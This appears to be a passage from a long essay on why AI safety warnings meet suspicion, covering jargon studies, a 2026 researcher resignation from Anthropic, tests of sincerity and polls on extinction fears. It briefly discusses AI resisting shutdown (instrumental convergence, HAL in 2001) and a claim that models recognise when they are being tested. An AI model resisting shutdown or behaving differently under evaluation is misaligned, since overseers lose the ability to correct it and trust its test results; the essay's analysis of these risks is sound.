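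The two accounts would lead to different suspicions of an AI safety researcher. A reader who blames the text for being hard to follow should find the argument weak. One who feels shut out should see the researcher as a member of an exclusive group, which is close to the complaint about a closed subculture. The experiment cannot show whether either happens, because its paragraphs had no named author for participants to distrust.

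### When jargon helps

Jargon does not always put readers off. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) tested 393 people in late March and early April 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the United States. Each person read a warning about COVID-19, a warning about floods or a text on federal emergency policy, in either plain or technical language. Jargon made the texts on floods and emergency policy harder to read, but not the one on COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock think people were frightened enough of the virus to pay attention to the content and ignore the style, and they conclude that experts need not simplify as much in a crisis.

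Another of their results gets less attention. Apart from its effect on reading ease, jargon made the messages more credible, by 0.35 points out of seven. Adding the two effects together gives a positive total for every topic:

| Topic | Effect of jargon on credibility through harder reading | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| Floods | −0.16 | +0.35 | +0.19 |
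| Emergency policy | −0.22 | +0.35 | +0.13 |

The totals are approximate because the statistical model assumes the same direct effect for every topic. But they suggest that people can find a technical text tiresome and still believe it slightly more, perhaps because it sounds like an expert wrote it. The headline finding, that jargon reduced persuasion for the two less urgent topics, refers only to the effect in the column on harder reading.

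*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) helps explain when each effect is stronger. Its nine experiments, with 6,698 people, compared complete explanations with circular ones, which restate what they are meant to explain. One circular explanation was that candy gives off light when crushed because crushing candy can produce light. Adding references to charged leptons and electromagnetic waves to circular explanations raised people's satisfaction with them by an average of 0.68 points. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction. When the explanation was complete, replacing plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points and made the explanation much harder to understand.

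Participants could tell that the plain circular explanations had a gap, but when they saw jargon, they assumed it filled the gap. Trying to write their own explanation was enough to weaken this illusion, and their satisfaction with the jargon-filled one dropped by 0.42 points. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025), a commentary on these experiments, accepts that jargon affects readers in different ways, which qualifies the simpler advice from Shulman's earlier work.

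A common short version of the AI argument is nearly circular. "AI will resist being switched off because of instrumental convergence" sounds like an explanation, but the term is just a name for that kind of behaviour. Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest that a stranger might find this sentence more convincing than it should be until somebody asks how instrumental convergence works. If the speaker can't answer, the stranger has a good reason for suspicion, unrelated to the effort of reading. A speaker who can explain the steps of the argument should do so in plain words.

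A stranger who hears a term like "p(doom)" may never ask what it means. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) reports an experiment in which jargon made employees less likely to seek information. This is a problem for anyone who relies on listeners to speak up when they don't understand a term.

### Judging the speaker's intentions

People can find a text hard to read without thinking its author dishonest. Zimmermann and Jucks (2018) address motive more directly in *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon*. They had 98 German speakers, most of them students, read ten online forum posts by experts about nutrition, five full of Greek and Latin terms and five in everyday German. Participants then rated the experts on seven-point scales. Jargon made the experts seem more competent, by 0.37 points, but less honest and principled,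 by about 0.15 points, and less concerned for other people's interests, by 0.19. The overall trustworthiness score hardly changed because these effects offset each other.

*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) tested the same idea on 1,192 people, many more than the first study. Authors who avoided jargon again seemed more honest and better intentioned, but this time they did not seem less expert. The effect on perceived intentions is therefore better supported than the effect on perceived expertise.

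That effect is small, though, and does not seem to extend to science as a whole. König, Altenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *How to Communicate Science to the Public?*, reviewed 171 publications and recommended avoiding jargon, mainly because readers then feel they understand more. They found that jargon had no effect on trust in science. In their summary table, they also warn that jargon might make scientists seem more benevolent and honest, the opposite of what Zimmermann and Jucks found. They may have misread a reversed scale, where 1 is the best score.

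Tone may matter more than vocabulary. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, 270 people read an answer to a health question in either neutral or enthusiastic language. They rated the enthusiastic author 3.85 for manipulativeness and the neutral one 2.70, a difference of nearly one standard deviation and about three times the effect of jargon on perceived concern for others. Whether they were told the author was a scientist or a lobbyist made almost no difference to how credible they found the message. An AI safety researcher who replaces every technical term with a plain one but speaks with great urgency could also end up looking less sincere, although the study tested enthusiasm rather than alarm.

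Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, explain why perceived intentions matter so much. People who meet a stranger quickly decide whether that person is on their side (what psychologists call warmth), and then whether the person is competent. Scientists in general do well on competence but not on warmth. *Where We Go From Here*, a 2026 paper by biologists, similarly reports that 89% of American adults consider scientists intelligent, but only 45% think they communicate well.

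In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, Susan Fiske says of scientists, "Our intentions are not necessarily trusted." Her research found that many people suspect scientists of wanting to gain research money, hurt corporations or show their superiority. Critics also accuse AI safety researchers of wanting money and showing off their superiority, so part of the suspicion may be what any scientist would face. If so, jargon does scientists more harm than good, because it makes them seem even less warm and at best adds to a reputation for competence they already have.

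A personal interest in the subject does not always count against a researcher. In *When research is me-search*, 314 people read about a fictional scientist, Dr. Lohr. Those who learned that Lohr was personally affected by the topic trusted the scientist slightly more (4.92 versus 4.66, a difference of a third of a standard deviation). A financial interest might well have had the opposite effect.

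The listeners in these studies have no quarrel with the speaker, but opponents judge each other more harshly. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. In the first, described in The Week's *Love and hate in Israel and Palestine*, 285 Americans rated how much love or hate motivated either their own party or the other one. Across the studies, each side thought its own members acted more from love and its rivals more from hate.

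According to Boston College, Liane Young, one of the researchers, suggested that this happens because people see members of their own group looking after one another but see their rivals mainly during heated arguments. The same could easily be true of AI. A critic who knows AI safety researchers only from arguments on social media never sees them worrying about their children, and the researchers rarely see what the critic cares about either.

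Waytz and colleagues also found that people judged their opponents' motives more accurately when they could earn money for it. The business students still overestimated what others knew, even when offered money. People may therefore be able to judge an opponent's motives better than they usually bother to, whereas the curse of knowledge persists even when they try. But the paid participants may just have given the kinder answer because they thought it would win the money. The two parties' supporters also have little in common with a person who has never thought about AI and hears a warning on the radio, so these results apply better to the fight between the AI industry and its critics than to the general public.

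### Familiarity and worry among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of experts, is the only one of these studies that deals with the vocabulary of AI safety. Besides the weak link between worry and knowing about instrumental convergence, it found a similar link for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew little about this term, 41% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it.

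The pattern varies by term and by opinion, however. Familiarity with "the AI alignment problem", the best known of the terms, barely correlated with any of the opinions. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with the belief about turning AI off, but at only 0.09 with the belief that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. More than three quarters of the experts held that second belief, including many who did not know the terms.

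Even a much stronger correlation would not show that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people may worry first and then read about them. A friend, an employer or a taste for philosophy could also lead someone both to read about the concepts and to worry. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, because Severin Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and only about one in ten replied. If experts replied mainly because they knew the field or had strong opinions about it, the survey could show a pattern that does not exist among experts in general.

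The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. They naturally knew the terms, and they rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated much more firmly than the others did, by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. A small group like this can produce a correlation on its own. Suppose that familiarity and worry had no connection at all among the other experts, or among the safety researchers. Suppose also that the safety researchers were a tenth of the sample and scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The correlation for the whole sample would then be

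−(0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.2

where 1.19 is the standard deviation of the answers about risk. The survey's actual figure was −0.23. The two numbers for familiarity are guesses, but they are plausible ones, and they show that most of the correlation could reflect who took the survey.

Field assigned the readings at random, but this did not test the effect of jargon, because the texts differed in author, subject and tone, and none was a plain-language version of another.

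### Testing distrust of AI safety researchers

No participant in these experiments was asked whether an AI safety researcher was sincere. The experiments also tested only words that readers could see were unfamiliar, not ordinary-looking ones such as "alignment".

A suitable experiment would start with one warning about AI and vary three things independently:

- the words, which are either the community's own or plain ones
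- the steps, so that some people read only the conclusion and others the whole argument
- the speaker, whom participants know either as an AI safety researcher or as a professor of engineering

All the texts would need the same tone, given how much enthusiasm affected the health readers. Participants would first say in their own words why they thought the speaker was giving the warning, since a list of motives might suggest some they hadn't considered. They would then separately rate the speaker's honesty, competence and concern for others, say whether they believed the warning, and try to restate the argument.

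If unfamiliar words cause the distrust, plain wording should make the speaker seem more honest even to people who read only the conclusion. If missing steps cause it, the full argument should help, especially among people who can restate it afterwards. If identical text raises trust in the professor much more than in the AI safety researcher, the problem is probably the speaker's reputation, and better explanations will not help much.

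The experiment would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 16/*d*² people in each group. The effect of jargon on perceived concern for others in Zimmermann and Jucks's study was about 0.3, but small studies often overestimate effects, so it would be safer to plan for 0.15. That takes about 700 people in each group, or 1,400 in all. Testing whether jargon harms perceptions of AI safety researchers by 0.15 more than it harms perceptions of professors would take about four times as many people, or 5,600. The experimenters would also have to recruit journalists and legislators' staff separately, because an ordinary online panel contains very few of them.

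## Do the people who warn believe what they say?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its basic abilities from vast amounts of text. He was little known outside the industry. His resignation is a good test of sincerity because it cost him money and because colleagues who could still lose their jobs answered him in public.

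### The thread and the replies

Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. In the full thread, available in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he predicted systems that could hack anything and gain real power and resources. In his third post, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he thought the public was hearing a toned-down version. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his claim that executives try to "sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately".

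By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, though X counts repeat views, so fewer people than that saw it. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky, who had been trying to get this kind of attention for years, wished a happy "Coxon Day" to everyone who would one day celebrate it.

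Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, since most Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year. He also points to "availability cascades", in which repetition alone makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

The replies are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers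 believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was speaking for himself, not the company, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that weekend, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and had been criticising the pace of the whole industry. That is a generous reading, since Coxon wrote in the first post of his thread, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Amodei would not give his own probability. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports his objection that a single number makes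 the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do.

### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

If warnings of danger can double as advertising, as critics of the industry say, then a warning alone is weak evidence that the speaker believes it. A costly signal, meaning an act that requires the speaker to give something up, can be stronger evidence because an insincere person would be less willing to make that sacrifice.

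Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left after four, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Nobody has published what his shares would have been worth, but someone motivated by money would surely have stayed until November.

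A worked example shows how much this should move a listener who starts out undecided, giving Coxon an even chance of being sincere. Assume that an insincere person is a quarter as likely as a sincere one to give up the equity, say 5% against 20%. Among 100 sincere and 100 insincere people in his position, 20 of the first group and 5 of the second would then walk away from the money. Coxon is one of those 25 people, and 20 of the 25 are sincere, so the listener should now be 80% confident in him. In terms of odds,

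odds afterwards = odds before × P(gives up equity | sincere) / P(gives up equity | insincere) = 1 × 4 = 4

and odds of 4 to 1 are the same as 80%. Only the ratio matters, so 4% and 1% would have given the same answer.

The result is sensitive to both inputs, though. A suspicious listener who began at 20% would end up at 50%. If insincere people were half as likely to leave as sincere people, rather than a quarter as likely, the undecided listener would reach only 67%.

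The ratio may well have been lower than four, because people leave new jobs for many reasons, and someone unhappy or exhausted might have gone anyway. Coxon had moved from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, and the change had not relieved his "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He also said that the money had barely figured in his decision. A sincere person might well say that, but it is also easier to say for someone who already owns shares in OpenAI.

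Coxon does own them and has not disclosed how many. In November, a Stanford professor asked him on stage why he hadn't given them up. He replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything, as reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

This damages the more flattering accounts of him, but it is weak evidence that he was lying. He had told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which was true but left out OpenAI. Still, someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would hardly accuse the company of gambling with everyone's lives, or suggest, as Coxon did, that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. His shares would lose value if governments listened to him. And if he likes money as much as he says, leaving Anthropic's money behind was a real sacrifice.

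Fame is a more plausible alternative, because he could eventually benefit from it. He had almost 300,000 followers on X within days. He had written the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, hoping it would go "a bit viral", according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Some sceptics took the planning as a sign of a campaign, but someone who really thought everybody might die would want readers as much as a publicity seeker would, so the planning is weak evidence of his motive. He also had no reason to expect such a large audience, since Sharma had resigned from the same company with a similar warning seven months earlier and had soon dropped out of the news.

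By November, Coxon was unsure whether he had been right to leave. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. But he gave no sign of being less afraid of AI.

The shares are evidence about only one man, however, and his main claim was about what other people believe. Hubinger and Marks are much better witnesses to that, because they work at Anthropic. An advertisement that uses danger normally ends by assuring customers that the company has the danger under control, but Hubinger ended by admitting that Anthropic didn't, while it was preparing to sell shares. That makes it hard to see his reply as advertising. But worrying about extinction is respectable inside Anthropic, and the chief executive agreed with Coxon within the week, so replying probably did Hubinger and Marks less harm than it would have at most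 companies.

### Older warnings, earlier resignations and private talk

Many warnings about AI are older than the money in it, which suggests that money isn't the main motive for them. Coxon came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, long before he was paid to train models, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei traces his work on the risks to 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper he links to deals mostly with accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking things over, so it is better evidence that he cared about safety early than that he feared extinction early.

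Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical estimate of the chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI was 10%, close to Hubinger's. The survey predates ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed it.

Early warnings are evidence of sincerity only for the people who gave them. If someone learned to talk about extinction in 2024, when it might help them get hired, what Bostrom wrote ten years before isn't evidence that they believe it.

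Earlier resignations, like Coxon's, suggest sincerity, but they are harder to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left the company in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sutskever left after disputes over the same issue. But Mills points out that people who resigned over safety before Coxon had generally worked for years and presumably kept their shares. Leike then joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Their actions are consistent with a sincere belief that OpenAI was careless, but are weaker evidence that they thought building such systems at all was likely to kill everyone.

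Many of these people moved in the same circles and read the same books, which makes their agreement weaker evidence about AI. Their shared background matters much less to whether they believe what they say, because two people can pick up the same mistaken belief from one book and both hold it sincerely.

What people say in private is useful evidence of their beliefs because they have less reason to promote something there. In 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's AI circles, describes her long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading companies. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and many said it was a scary time. This supports Coxon's claim that people in the industry are privately afraid,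 but the view they shared was that many jobs would soon disappear. Sun found that some also thought AI might kill everyone, but she doesn't say how many.

Sun also gives grounds for doubting that the people who warn are sincere. She says AI companies have spent about five years using messages about risk to attract talented staff and investors. She thinks some researchers build AI partly to secure a stake in the future for themselves and their families, in case everyone else ends up in a "permanent underclass". Companies pay enormous salaries to the few people who can do this work, and those salaries give them a strong reason to find arguments for continuing.

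The most obvious evidence against their sincerity is that work on AI continues. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. People who believed a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would not normally drive their families across it. But people often act against beliefs they really hold, as doctors who smoke do. Those building AI may also believe that someone else will build it if they don't, which can make the work seem reasonable even to someone who truly fears it.

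Coxon, Hubinger and Marks probably mean what they say. The evidence of sincerity is weaker for executives, whose warnings have more commercial value, and weaker still for the hundreds of staff who have said nothing in public.

### Sincere people can be wrong

In October 1844, thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on a particular day. Some left their crops to rot in the fields. This was convincing evidence that they believed the prediction, but it was no evidence that the date was right.

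Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was honest but partly mistaken. He disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do, but found his account of how the companies think plausible and disturbing. Josh Marshall, who quotes Marcus in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, notes that left-leaning critics had mostly responded that the companies were just trying to scare people. Marshall thinks that answer is too easy. But he can't see where anybody gets a 10% or a 50% chance of extinction, and he agrees with Marcus that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come.

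Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made a similar objection. He compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking the person who services your air conditioning about climate change.

The comparison is fair to Coxon's forecast but not to everything he said. He told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". As a pretraining researcher, he is well placed to know that, but outsiders can't see it for themselves, so they depend heavily on his honesty. They depend on it much less when he predicts what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has observed one and even an honest prediction could be badly wrong.

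### "If they believe it, why do they build it?"

The public can more or less ignore someone who lies about a danger to sell a product. Researchers who convince the public that they are sincere face a new problem, because it is much more alarming for someone to believe in a danger and create it anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives the obvious response, "Then why are you racing to build it?", and observes that critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

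The day after the resignation, Cal Newport published a blog post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026). In his summary, employees of an American company had announced that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably couldn't prevent it from going off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping.

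Newport doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks, and can run for days without supervision. He compares making them more powerful to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting the horses loose in Times Square. He thinks the companies could stop work on such agents with almost no loss of revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

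His anger is consistent with his belief that the danger is imaginary. A man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun into a crowd has done something terrible even if the gun turns out to be empty. But "threat" is the wrong word, because a threat is meant to make people do something, and Hubinger was confessing to a risk he wished were smaller. Recklessness would be a fairer charge, and perhaps no less serious.

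Newport is less convincing when he says Hubinger was "likely referring" to the hacking agents, because Hubinger wrote about having no plan for superintelligence. The claim about revenue is doubtful too, because many businesses would pay for an agent that can work for days without supervision.

The companies answer that somebody else would build AI less carefully. Coxon described this in his fourth post as the view inside Anthropic, and Marks gave fear of "less responsible" competitors and commercial pressure as reasons that companies continue. Amodei makes the fullest case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, such as cures for diseases, or else leave it to authoritarian governments. In the November sequel, he adds that a careful company can reduce the risk by developing safety methods that others copy and by competing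 with them to be responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

A researcher could sincerely accept this if she thought the chance of catastrophe was 12% without Anthropic and 10% with it. She could then honestly say both that her work might kill everyone and that it makes everyone safer. But if Anthropic also speeds up its rivals, and the chance with it is really 14%, she is doing harm. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so nobody can check which of these figures is closer to the truth.

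Critics reject the argument partly because any company can make it. If five companies each consider themselves the most careful, all five will build, and at least four of them will be wrong. The argument can also make itself true, since each company that decides to race convinces the others that racing is inevitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz makes this sort of complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei, writing that by declaring that others will go ahead regardless, Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing". Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing on.

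Coxon's deepest objection is about who decides whether to take the risk. He called joining the race an arrogant gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Even if Amodei's estimate of the risk were right, the people exposed to it never agreed to it. Amodei partly agrees. He told CNN that he was uneasy about private companies controlling the technology, and he wants governments to help set the pace.

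He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's reply makes that promise less reassuring, because a company with no plan can still believe that one is possible. It could therefore go on building for as long as the question stayed open.

The blogger paddo dismissed Amodei's agreement with Coxon as a gesture that "cost nothing and changed nothing". He had a point in September, when Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Because a delay can set a company back in a race, this is some evidence that he believes his warnings, but it was a fairly small sacrifice and could also have been a way to please regulators.

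### Believing the staff and doubting the company

A company's executives, staff and shareholders want different things, so it does not have beliefs in the way an employee does. Some of its investors may never have thought about extinction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down although his own company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to expand.

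At Stanford, Coxon accused the companies of paying "lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees" and prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, the staff are sincere and their employers are humouring them. This is only his opinion, and he had worked at Anthropic for just four months, but it fits Sun's observation that talk of risk helps with recruitment. A researcher's warning can be honest and still useful to their employer, so the charge of hype could be partly true even if nobody has lied. Even a legislator who fully believes Hubinger's reply has good reason to check whether the rules Anthropic proposes would benefit Anthropic.

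## What the public thinks of the danger and of those who warn of it

In September 2026 several pollsters asked Americans about the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and most of those who answered took it seriously. This is unexpected if inferential distance explains why people are suspicious of AI safety researchers, because the public should then find the idea hard to take seriously.

### The September polls

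Less than a week after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the research firm Public First began a poll for Politico that asked people how great the risk was. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers at the upper end of the scale, and Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports those at the lower end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey from the same week, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one from the week after.

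| Poll | Dates and sample | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very low, 7% none |
| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Their worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Their concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

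Politico's first three answers add up to 63%, and Quinnipiac's first two to 73%. Both totals include many people who may not be very worried. "Moderate risk" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and people can easily tell a pollster they are somewhat concerned about the end of the world without worrying much about it. On a stricter count, 37% in Politico's poll see at least a significant risk, and 38% in Quinnipiac's are very concerned. These figures are much closer together, and each is still more than a third of the country.

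The 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, whose "above 10%" alarmed so many people, and closer to MIRI's leadership. Some of them may have clicked through an online form without much thought, but Americans' overall level of worry was not unusual. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk.

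The American left and right agreed only roughly, though Blaze Media emphasised how close they were. Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters chose "almost certainly", but 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters chose that or one of the next two answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap between the parties. In that poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

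### Opinion before the resignation

Coxon's thread had spread so widely that the September polls might have reflected an unusual public mood. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Yet opinion had hardly moved on questions that pollsters had asked before. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for that change is

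1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.038

or nearly four points, so a rise of three could be chance.

Neither question mentions extinction, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about AI in daily life. The best evidence on fear of extinction is a 2023 YouGov poll that asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Already, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen since March of that year. Over the longer period, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026), concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

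Nearly half the public was already worried about extinction three years before Coxon resigned, when very few people could have heard the full argument for that worry. He may have added to the public's concerns, which YouGov's headline described as "rising quickly."

Comparing polls with different wording would be a misleading way to measure his effect. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that in early June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Politico's 63% is more than twice that, but "likely" is a much stricter test than "moderate risk".

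### The same fear for different reasons

The public reaches a conclusion similar to that of AI safety researchers, but often for different reasons. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The argument that connects chatbots to extinction is mainly about autonomous AI.

Which danger people fear affects what they would want done. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot wants to control who can use it. Making the system follow its user's instructions more reliably would not reassure that person, because it would also make the system more useful to the terrorist. However, Quinnipiac made people choose between the two dangers, and many who chose misuse may fear both. When CBS News asked about each danger separately, a majority worried about AI acting on its own, and even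 more worried about people using it to do harm.

The Pew Research Center asked Americans to name the main risks of AI in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described some of the answers in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Respondents often mentioned losing human abilities, and one teacher feared that children would never develop their own curiosity. A notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam thinks films have prepared people to fear AI in a way they never did for the smartphone.

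Comparisons with films tend to embarrass AI safety researchers, but the films may have saved them some explaining. In *2001*, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because it thinks they would endanger the mission. This is very nearly instrumental convergence. But the film gives its audience no reason to expect such behaviour from the products of real companies, which would require the other steps in the argument. The fears of people who got them from a film are also weak evidence of the danger, as are those of people who have all read the same essays, because they were not formed independently.

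Worry about jobs can also lead people to support slowing AI down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of respondents chose "too fast". About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He and a researcher at MIRI might both sign a petition to slow AI down, but for very different reasons.

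Support for a slowdown also depends on the options a poll offers. Politico found 48% for a pause in development and 31% against. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In a June 2026 poll by AIPI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead.

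### What AI researchers worry about

Critics of the warnings can point to a survey in which AI researchers seem much calmer than the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies, from June and July 2024, to a survey emailed to 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI. The respondents were AI researchers of all kinds, including scientists who apply AI in other fields, rather than AI safety researchers specifically.

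One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues correctly describe the 3% as the share of AI researchers who were most worried about existential risk. That is easily shortened to "3% of AI researchers worry about extinction", which is a different claim and probably false. Suppose that 1,000 researchers all see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with lies. If a pollster asked what worried them most, they might all name the lies, and a newspaper could report that 0% were worried about extinction. If a second pollster asked the same people how likely extinction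 was, the newspaper would report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance.

Something like this may have happened with real surveys. The typical answer in the 2022 AI Impacts survey was 5%, and more than three quarters of the experts in Field's survey thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The samples differ, but a single group of people could quite consistently give all three results. (The 5% and the 3.4% look alike only by accident, since the first is a probability and the second is a share of people.)

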